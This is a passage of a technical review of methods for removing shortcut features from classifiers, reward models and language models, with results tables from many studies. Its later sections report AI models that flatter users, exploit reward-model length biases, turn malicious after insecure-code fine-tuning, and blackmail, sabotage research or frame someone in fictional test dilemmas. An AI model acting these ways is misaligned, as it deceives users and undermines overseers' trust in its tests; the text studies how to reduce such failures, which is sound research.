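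If the representation has a tissue coordinate and a colour coordinate, and the output is 2 × tissue + 3 × colour, then the direction (0, 1) gives a penalty of 3² = 9. Training can remove this penalty by reducing the colour weight to zero. But if the estimated direction includes some tissue, say (0.6, 0.8), then with the tissue weight still at 2, the penalty is zero when the colour weight w satisfies 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × w = 0, so w = −1.5. A strong penalty along a badly estimated direction would therefore make the network use colour with the opposite sign.

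How the artifact's direction is estimated therefore matters a great deal. In tests with artificial artifacts on one network, Dreyer and colleagues found that directions from common classifiers such as support vector machines had an overall alignment below 60% with the true change in the representation, while a direction based on the covariance between the representation and the artifact exceeded 90%. On the tissue slides, however, the covariance with colour also reflects the diagnosis, as it did for LEACE, so a developer should compute it among slides with the same diagnosis.

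The method can also limit the repair to particular classes. Delzer and Bender point out that a shortcut for one class may be a valid cue for another. Dreyer and colleagues made a network ignore timestamps when recognising a tench, a kind of fish, but let it keep using related features to recognise a digital clock. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) addresses the same problem in P-ClArC. It reports that artifact directions correlate strongly with those of other concepts, and it applies the correction only when the model predicts certain classes or when the artifact is present.

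RR-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the artifact for every network and dataset the team tested, but lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 5.5 percentage points. Some loss on clean images is likely if useful features share the penalized direction, and a stronger penalty makes the loss larger.

### Requiring the same answer for a pair

A consistency penalty compares the model's scores on two versions of an example. If x is a purple slide and x′ is the same slide in pink, the developer adds λ(f(x) − f(x′))² to the loss, where f is the model's score. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.25λ. Because the penalty compares the scores at both colours, it detects a network whose score is flat near each colour but changes steeply between them. The penalty doesn't depend on the diagnosis, so the developer can also use slides that don't have one.

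A network that gives every slide the same score also has zero penalty, so it still needs the ordinary loss to learn the diagnosis. As with edited counterexamples, the pair must differ only in the shortcut feature.

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, use a similar penalty without real pairs or labels for the shortcut:

1. Train an autoencoder that compresses each image into a list of numbers, encouraging each number to represent a separate feature.
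2. Measure how strongly each number correlates with the label.
3. Add random noise to each number in proportion to that correlation.
4. Train the classifier to give the right answer on the noisy version and nearly the same output on both versions.

They prove that, for small amounts of noise, this is equivalent to penalising the classifier's squared sensitivity to each number, plus a term for curvature, both weighted by the square of that number's correlation with the label. In their coloured digits, the number for colour had a correlation of 0.72 with the label. A number with a correlation of 0.1 would get a penalty about 52 times weaker.

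To test the method, they varied the share of training images in which colour matched the label. In the test data, colour usually pointed to the wrong label. A quarter of all labels were random errors, so a perfect digit classifier would score 75%.

| Training images in which colour matched the label | Ordinary training | With targeted noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
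| 90% | 27.3% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

The result in the last row is impressive because there are no counterexamples in that case, so reweighting can do nothing. In the first row, where there is no shortcut, the repair lowers the score by about four points. Adding equal noise to every number did not help.

But the method assumes that the shortcut correlates with the label more strongly than any core feature. This held for the coloured digits because of the label errors. If one number captured the tissue perfectly, its correlation with the diagnosis would be 1, compared with 0.96 for colour, and the method would penalise tissue slightly more than colour. The method is safer when the core feature is spread over many numbers that each correlate weakly with the label. The results on harder images were mixed. Without any counterexamples in training, worst-group accuracy rose from 27.5%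 to 58.9% for hair colour, but only from 23.9% to 31.0% for birds. On tissue slides from unseen hospitals, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.3%, which is within the variation between runs.

### Keeping the shortcut in a separate part of the network

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) splits a network's representation into two parts, z₁ and z₂. The network predicts the diagnosis from z₁ and the shortcut feature from z₂, and a penalty λD(z₁, z₂) discourages statistical dependence between them. The method requires labels for the shortcut feature.

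The shortcut matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images, and the relationship was reversed in the test data. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The other was to detect drusen, deposits under the retina, with an artificial image distortion as the shortcut. The table also shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the shortcut feature from z₁, where 50% is chance.

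| Method | Lungs, AUC | Sex read from z₁ | Retina, AUC | Distortion read from z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46% | 85% | 74% | 84% |
| Balanced groups | 84% | 67% | 90% | 80% |
| Distance correlation | 49% | 76% | 88% | 77% |
| Distance correlation, balanced groups | 85% | 54% | 98% | 55% |
| Mutual information | 85% | 52% | 97% | 53% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, balanced groups | 77% | 60% | 93% | 96% |

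Distance correlation and mutual information are both zero only if the two parts are independent. On the chest X-rays, distance correlation did little until Müller and Berens also balanced the groups. If sex and diagnosis are strongly related in the training data, two parts that predict them well cannot be independent, so the penalty conflicts with the task. Balancing removes this conflict, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the mutual information penalty worked without balancing.

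Maximum mean discrepancy was a poor choice for this purpose. As used here, it is zero when z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, even if one is a copy of the other. That may be why z₁ still revealed the distortion in 96% of the retinal images.

Balancing alone matched the best methods on the lung task but left more information about sex in z₁. The high AUC on reversed data suggests that the predictions mostly did not use this information, but it would matter if someone later refitted the last layer on unbalanced data.

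### When penalties suppress the core feature

A penalty can target a shortcut only if something distinguishes the shortcut from the core features. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied what happens when that information is incomplete. Their linear model receives some features that experts know to be sound and a mixture of unidentified core features and shortcuts. Four kinds of penalty on the weights are meant to make the model prefer the known features.

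In the linear model, the penalties worked when the shortcut correlated only with the known features, because the model could use those features instead. Three of the four failed when the shortcut correlated with the unidentified core features. To see why, suppose the outcome is the sum of two unidentified core features, u₁ + u₂, and a shortcut s happens to equal that sum in the training data.

- **A penalty on absolute weights (L1)** costs 1 + 1 = 2 if the model uses the core features and 1 if it uses the shortcut, so the model relies entirely on s.
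- **A penalty on squared weights (L2)** is smallest when s has a weight of 2/3 and each core feature has 1/3. It has weakened the core features and left most of the effect with the shortcut.
- **A causal-effect penalty** divides the penalty on each squared weight by an estimate of that feature's true effect. If the estimate is 0.001 for s and 1 for the others, s gets a weight of only 0.002.

The causal-effect penalty was also the one that succeeded in Hong and colleagues' synthetic experiments, but they had themselves set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and the other effects to 1. A developer would have to estimate these effects, and a wrong estimate could protect the shortcut and suppress a core feature.

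On real data, the results depended on how the features overlapped. The penalties worked on coloured digits over a wide range of strengths. On language inference, where negation was the shortcut, penalties strong enough to reduce its influence also made the predictions worse. When Hong and colleagues replaced the linear model with a small neural network, the penalties failed even when the shortcut correlated only with known features. The later layers may have compensated for the penalty's effect on the first layer.

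These experiments tested penalties on weights, not on derivatives or on differences between pairs. A mask or a good counterfactual pair shows which feature is the shortcut, information that L1 and L2 penalties lack. But the linear example applies to any method that identifies the shortcut only by its correlation with the label, and Pal and colleagues' targeted noise depends on that correlation.

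## Repairing shortcuts in reward models and language models

Most prompts have no single correct answer, so developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second network that scores its answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked by a person or another language model. If longer, more flattering or more heavily formatted answers are usually marked as better, the reward model can learn to score those features instead of quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several such features by counting, for example, characters, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks.

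### How training amplifies a mild preference

Reward models usually calculate the probability that annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2 as 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time, the reward model fits this by scoring the longer one ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 higher.

Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the two answers were equally likely before training, the odds in favour of the longer one become exp(0.62/β). With β = 1, the language model gives the longer answer 65% of the time, as often as the annotators chose it. With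 β = 0.1, the odds are about 490 to 1.

The same thing can happen with flattery, or *sycophancy*, which includes agreeing with a user who is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), scored answers to prompts that contained a misconception. For a significant share of the prompts, answers that agreed with the misconception earned a higher average reward than answers that corrected it.

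Reward models can be sycophantic even on questions they otherwise score correctly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, using only questions on which the model scored the correct option highest when the user suggested nothing. All five still showed significant sycophancy once the user made a suggestion, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest.

Specifying what a repaired reward model should do is also harder than it was for the tissue slides. A mathematical proof needs more words than a date, and agreement is right when the user is right, so length and agreement should both still have some effect on the reward. Flattery also takes many forms, including praise, agreement and omitted criticism, and no single column or region of the input contains them all.

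### Penalising length

The simplest repair is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small open language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the reward r − λ × (tokens/100), where a token is a word or part of one. They trained it four times at each of three penalty strengths, λ.

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
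|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages hedging, and that training for a high score then raises confidence instead of length. This explains the overconfidence better than it explains the 15-point fall in factual accuracy, some of which might come from cutting useful text. A developer who looked only at length and multiple-choice accuracy would have thought the repair worked.

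The city-car classifier similarly became less accurate on images with a misleading object after a repair to the background. A length penalty might also encourage flattery, because flattering answers can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. However, their own training runs showed no significant change in flattery.

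### Why a fixed test set can miss the damage

They also tested a published repair that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. On a standard set of prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most recent models tended to give shorter answers higher rewards after the repair, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one.

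An invented example shows how this can happen:

| Prompt | Answer length | Reward after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 tokens | 1.5 |
| A | 200 tokens | 0.5 |
| B | 300 tokens | 2.0 |
| B | 400 tokens | 1.0 |

For both prompts, the shorter answer gets one point more reward. The language model only chooses among answers to the same prompt, so training would make its answers shorter, even though the correlation between length and reward across all four answers is zero.

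On school mathematics problems, however, all five reward models preferred longer answers to the same problem after the repair, four of them more strongly than before. When Lamparth and colleagues used the repaired reward models to pick the best of several answers, accuracy on these problems fell by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model. On the general prompts, quality fell in two cases and rose in two others.

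They argue that this happens because developers measure a reward model's biases on a fixed set of answers, but the language model starts giving new answers during training. They prove that no score computed on the fixed set can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or one that removes something useful, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. In the proof, changing only the language model that training starts from produces all three outcomes, with the same reward model, repair and test answers.

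To judge a repair, a developer therefore has to train a language model against the repaired reward, or at least use that reward to select among the model's answers, and then measure quality and other biases. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with all of this evidence. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting. Another twelve showed a gain in quality but had too little evidence about other biases to rule out a shift, so the published results don't show whether those repairs worked.

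### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

*ODIN* (2024) tries to learn an answer's quality and length separately. The reward model has two outputs that share one internal representation. Training makes one output correlate with length and keeps the other uncorrelated with it, while their sum has to predict which answer people preferred. The developer then discards the length output and uses the other to train the language model.

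Human and automated judges may prefer long answers, so a higher quality score may only reflect greater length. *ODIN* therefore compares methods by the quality they achieve at a given length. Its method achieved a better trade-off between quality and length than existing methods, including length penalties, under two reinforcement learning algorithms. The tests covered only verbosity and left other shortcuts to future work.

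The method has a drawback where length is a legitimate sign of quality. Suppose completeness and length, both measured in standard deviations from the average, have a correlation of 0.5. In the simplest linear case, the part of completeness uncorrelated with length is completeness − 0.5 × length. An answer that is one standard deviation more complete than average but two standard deviations longer then scores 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so it gets no credit for being more complete. Whether that is a fault depends on the prompt, since the extra length may be padding in a chat but essential in a proof.

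*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also splits the representation into features that should determine the reward and features that should not. In one test, adding a sycophantic prefix to answers in the training data lowered the standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points on familiar data and 5.8 points on unfamiliar data. The split model's accuracy fell by much less.

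*HARVE* (2026) repairs a trained reward model without retraining it. It compares good answers with matched answers that exploit a known weakness and finds the directions in which their representations differ. It then removes the part of the last layer's weights that lies along those directions. In tests on eight reward models, it improved resistance to exploitation more than fine-tuning did and preserved general performance.

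Removing these directions has the same effect on the score as an orthogonal projection of the representation, so it also weakens a core feature that overlaps with them, such as helpfulness. Reinforcement learning with the same β then moves the language model less towards helpful answers, even if the ranking of answers stays the same.

### Writing the reward as a list of behaviours

A reward model can also give flattery its own visible weight, as the logistic regression did for asthma. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from a list of named behaviours, each with a coefficient. The coefficients were fitted to preferences that the language model Gemma expressed under the guidance of a constitution in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted coefficient for sycophancy was positive,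 so the written instructions had not kept the shortcut out of Gemma's labels.

Because the coefficient is visible, a developer can change it. In the paper, a larger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the ratings the same text received when users said they liked it and when they said they disliked it. A second version, which required a coefficient of zero or more for every desirable behaviour and zero or less for every undesirable one, had similar results.

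This is a monotonic constraint. As with asthma and wheezing, fitting the coefficients under it can shift part of the effect to a related behaviour, such as warmth.

### Correcting the preference data

*RRM* (2024), short for robust reward model, is based on the idea that an answer's quality depends on the prompt, while its length and formatting do not. It adds training pairs that contain an answer to the prompt and a random answer to another prompt, and labels the first as better.

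Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the original pairs. For each original pair, the developer adds two more by matching the preferred answer and the rejected answer each with an answer drawn from the whole dataset. The longer answer wins half of the added pairs, so it now wins (70 + 50 + 50)/3 = 57% of all pairs.

But a reward model can fit the added pairs by checking whether an answer is relevant, and still use length to choose between two relevant answers, where the longer one still wins 70% of the time. The developer can discourage this by also adding pairs of irrelevant answers labelled as ties, so that a longer answer gets no higher reward there. Matching the answers in each pair on features such as length would address the problem more directly, and *RRM* suggests this as future work.

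The method improved both the reward model's accuracy and the language models trained with it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the re-pairing effective. That paper's own method searches for answers that fool the reward model and adds them to the reward model's training data. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit and produced better language models. The paper also cites several studies in which averaging or otherwise combining reward models slowed exploitation but did not prevent it.

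### Adding counterfactual pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a language model to create counterfactual pairs that target length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For vagueness, the language model first rewrites an answer as a broad overview of many topics without detail. It then makes the overview concrete by going deeper into the most relevant topic, while keeping roughly the same length.

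Using a second rewrite instead of the original answer has two advantages. Both versions then share the rewriting model's stylistic habits, so those habits don't distinguish them, and the instruction on length keeps the reward model from accidentally learning a length preference. Fine-tuning on these pairs, with the inflated version marked as worse, reduced the reward models' bias but did not eliminate it.

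*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) presents CROME, a method that trains a reward model on two kinds of answer pairs. For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that should decide the comparison, such as accuracy, then makes an answer better or worse in one of them. The better version is labeled as preferred. Pairs of the second kind differ only in irrelevant features, such as style, and are labeled as ties. The ties teach the reward model to ignore those features, while the quality edits make it less likely to ignore important qualities too.

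The paper compared CROME with *RRM* on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, over three training runs. CROME's average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher for reward models that compare two answers directly and 2.0 points higher for those that score each answer separately. The 2.0-point gain came almost entirely from one of RewardBench's four categories, and CROME was less accurate than RRM in two others, by 0.9 and 3.3 points. RewardBench uses a fixed set of answers, so these results can't show how a language model would behave after being trained with the repaired reward model.

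### Keeping a concept out of fine-tuning

A language model can also learn a shortcut directly from its fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, as if it had learned to be harmful in general. The data are consistent with both general harmfulness and the narrower habit of writing insecure code.

Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, control which lesson the model learns without changing the data:

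1. Use interpretability tools, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find directions in the model's internal representation that seem to represent the unwanted concept.
2. During fine-tuning, project those directions out of the representation on every example.
3. Use the fine-tuned model without the projection.

To see why this can work, suppose the output includes a term b × k, where k is the strength of the unwanted concept and b is its weight. Training updates b in proportion to k, so if the projection sets k to zero, b does not change and the model has to fit the data in some other way. Erasing the concept after training would require undoing a change that had already spread through the network.

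In the insecure-code experiment, the method cut malicious answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. However, someone still has to recognise the unwanted concept among the candidate directions. A related concept left in the model could also take its place, as "water" replaced the deleted backgrounds in the bird classifier.

### Training on cases like the test

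Sometimes a developer has only examples of bad behaviour and doesn't know which concept to remove. The obvious repair is to train on similar examples with good behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). The model sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

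Researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on answers in which it resisted the temptation. They then tried answers that also reasoned about ethics, and finally a very different dataset, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training data | Approximate size | Bad behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
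| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final revision of the answers | 3 million tokens | 19% |

The advice data matched the result of the largest set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text. This depended on the quality of the answers. The advice data hardly helped without the final revision, in which a model rewrote each answer to follow Claude's constitution more closely (last row).

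The difference was greater outside the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score there. One possible reason is that training on dilemmas taught the model to recognise a certain type of story and decline, which would itself be a shortcut, but they did not test this explanation. A model trained on cases like the test can pass it and still misbehave elsewhere, so the developer can no longer rely on the test to detect the problem.

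Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about how they should behave.

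### How far broader training carries over

Training on several tests at once can work better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to find training methods for ten failures in small open language models, including sycophancy and deception. For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once and did not see one additional benchmark.

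A method's score was based on how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed on each benchmark, averaged with a geometric mean. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so a method could not succeed by fixing one test. The best methods scored from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task measures success). They improved results on the unseen benchmark for all ten failures, and also worked on larger models. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

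The repairs probably made the models worse at following instructions, but the checks for lost ability were mostly too insensitive to detect this. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced performance on three tests of general ability. But the instruction-following test used only 200 prompts, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to count as significant. Scores on this test fell for all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain why all ten scores fell.

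In another experiment, an agent created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After training on them, the model scored 65% for alignment in automated audits, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is weaker evidence of generalisation, because the agent had used the same kind of audit to choose among its solutions.

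Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic, reporting that in Anthropic's experience alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a research team's overall judgement, not a controlled experiment, but it covers more kinds of training than either of the other two papers. The team has made studying generalisation one of its priorities.

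Developers usually leave a classifier unchanged after a repair, but they often keep training a language model, which can bring the old behaviour back. The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues obtained survived further reinforcement learning, but that training was itself meant to make the model less harmful, so it was unlikely to undo them. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Neither group tested the harder case, in which later training rewards the old behaviour, for example through a reward model that still favours agreement.

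## Choosing among the remedies: what direct comparisons found

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce one remedy and test it against a few others. Studies that compare many remedies on equal terms seem to contradict each other. Generated counterexamples did best overall when there were only a handful of minority images, and rebalancing the groups often did little, but rebalancing was hard to beat when there were hundreds or thousands.

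### Five remedies with eight minority images

Delzer and Bender applied five remedies to the same biased networks. They used the five tasks from the earlier tests of CFKD: squares, smiles, hair colour, tissue and follicles. For every task except follicles, they built two datasets of 1,000 images. One has two minority groups, like the tissue example. The other has only one, because the shortcut feature is evenly spread in one class. In the tissue version, for instance, half of the healthy slides come from each hospital, but 98% of the cancer slides come from a single hospital. Each minority group has eight training images and two validation images.

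Last-layer retraining, Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC all had correct group labels. P-ClArC projects the shortcut out of the representation, and RR-ClArC penalises the network's response to it. CFKD needs no group labels but relies on a teacher to judge generated counterexamples. Each cell gives mean group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Data (minority groups) | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
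|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (2) | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares (1) | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling (2) | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling (1) | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
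| Hair colour (2) | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Hair colour (1) | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Tissue (2) | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Tissue (1) | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
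| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| **Average, all nine** | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |
| **Average, last three** | 67.7 / 33.1 | 75.9 / 51.4 | 77.6 / 65.4 | 76.7 / 64.9 | 78.7 / 63.4 | 79.3 / 49.6 |

CFKD had the highest mean group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but the highest worst-group accuracy on only four. Its lead came mostly from the squares and faces datasets. On the three medical datasets, the five remedies' mean group accuracies were on average within 3.4 points of each other, and CFKD had the lowest worst-group accuracy.

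On the tissue slides with one minority group, CFKD left mean group accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The worst group is probably the cancer slides from the rarer hospital. If so, the network missed 58% of those cancers before the repair and 64% after it. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause of the drop. The generated slides looked plausible to them, but judging such slides takes a pathologist's knowledge.

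P-ClArC was the only remedy that raised both measures on every dataset, though it never came first in mean group accuracy. It usually took only a minute or two of fine-tuning, whereas Group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data and CFKD needed the most computation.

### How the design affected the ranking

The comparison probably understates how well last-layer retraining and Group DRO work. Last-layer retraining reused images that the network had usually memorised, so there was almost no error left to learn from. The method did well on the follicles, where the network started at only 81.6% on the images used for retraining. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage because it normally trains a network from scratch, but here it started with a trained one.

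The results also depend on the implementation. On the tissue slides with two minority groups, last-layer retraining scored 71.9% in Bender and colleagues' 2025 paper but 63.2% in the 2026 study, although the uncorrected network scored 55.3% in both.

CFKD, by contrast, used a teacher network trained on data without the shortcut. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD improved accuracy on the squares and smiling faces even when the data contained no shortcut. They attribute this to other, unknown confounders, but the teacher's better training data could also explain it. Some of CFKD's gains may therefore have little to do with the shortcut.

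Delzer and Bender generated four edits for each training and validation image, or 4,000 per dataset of 1,000 images. A human teacher who spent ten seconds judging each edit would need about 11 hours per dataset.

The teacher also helped choose CFKD's final model. For the other four remedies, Delzer and Bender had to choose settings by mean group accuracy on the tiny validation sets, and a poor choice could reduce accuracy. On the follicles, P-ClArC scored 76.6% with the chosen settings but would have scored 81.1% with a different way of estimating the shortcut's direction.

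Bender, the study's second author, developed CFKD, and Delzer co-authored the 2025 paper. The two papers give identical CFKD scores on the five tasks they share, so the 2026 study does not independently replicate those results.

### Group labels from clustering

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the network's decisions. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Even for those five, automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually drew the cluster boundaries by hand, knowing which shortcut to look for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have done the same.

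SpRAy sometimes found a different pattern. On tissue slides, it picked out a black bar that happened to appear only on healthy tissue. On the hair-colour photographs, it grouped people by background colour.

The table shows mean group accuracy with correct labels and then with SpRAy's labels.

| Data (minority groups) | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
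| Squares (2) | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares (1) | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling (2) | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Tissue (1) | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Mean group accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy for the worst-performing group. On the tissue slides, using SpRAy's labels lowered Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC also ended below the uncorrected network, while last-layer retraining still had a worst-group accuracy of 57.5%.

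The results on the squares give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. SpRAy's labels for the squares were almost entirely correct, yet P-ClArC's score fell by 9.0 points on one version and RR-ClArC's rose by 7.2 on the other. Only two of CFKD's six leads in mean group accuracy are larger than nine points.

Other methods work without group labels, including GEORGE and ExMap, which *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses for comparison. Delzer and Bender did not test them, so it is unclear whether they would perform better with such small groups.

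### Benchmarks with more minority data

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SubpopBench, which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets. It includes the hair-colour task, but with 162,770 training photographs, 1,387 of them in the smallest group. The next table shows its results beside Delzer and Bender's for the version with one minority group. Precision is the share of images given a label for which that label is correct, and the table shows the lower of the two classes' precisions.

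| Method | Worst group, 8 minority images | Worst group, 1,387 minority images | Lowest precision, 1,387 minority images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.6% | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Reweighting the groups | – | 89.7% | 63.2% |
| Group DRO | 43.0% | 89.0% | 61.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 41.8% | 90.4% | 63.2% |

With enough minority photographs, reweighting did about as well as the more elaborate methods. The SubpopBench figures are best cases, because Yang and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy in the worst test group when group labels were available. The last column shows a drawback of all three repairs. The affected label is probably "blond", the rarer one, which would mean that more of the people the model labels blond are not blond. In a cancer test, the equivalent would be more false alarms.

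The two studies differ in their networks' starting weights as well as in the number of minority images. Delzer and Bender's networks started from random weights, while those trained on SubpopBench's bird photographs had already learned from a large general image collection. The smallest group of bird photographs has just 56 training images, yet reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 86.9%, and last-layer retraining reached 91.0%.

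Pretraining also helped on the tissue slides. In Bender and colleagues' tests, the classifier built on a pathology model started about 15 points ahead of the network trained from scratch. With the pretrained classifier, CFKD's lead over last-layer retraining was 1.6 points, down from 6.8.

Even ordinary training benefits from some minority images. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ordinary training achieved a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% on the usual bird photographs, but 46.4% on a version in which the background always matched the bird.

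Yang and colleagues also tested the methods without group labels, when those such as Group DRO can balance only the classes. Averaged over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 64.3% for resampling the classes equally and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. Four specialised methods did worse than ordinary training. A repair is not always worth the effort. On one set of chest X-rays, ordinary training reached 68.6% and the best method 68.7%.

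Methods that train without group labels usually still use them to choose the final model, as did every method compared in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025). When no group labels are available, Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the highest accuracy in its worst class. On six datasets, worst-group accuracy was an average of 1.8 points lower with this method than with an ideal choice, and 15.0 points lower when the model was chosen by overall accuracy.

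### Can a benchmark pick the remedy?

Benchmarks can disagree about which method is best. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that last-layer retraining ranked first on the bird photographs and second to last on NICO++, another image collection. They propose measuring how much harder the shortcut makes the task:

K = log [P(correct labels in the worst group | reweighted model) / P(correct labels in the worst group | ordinary model)]

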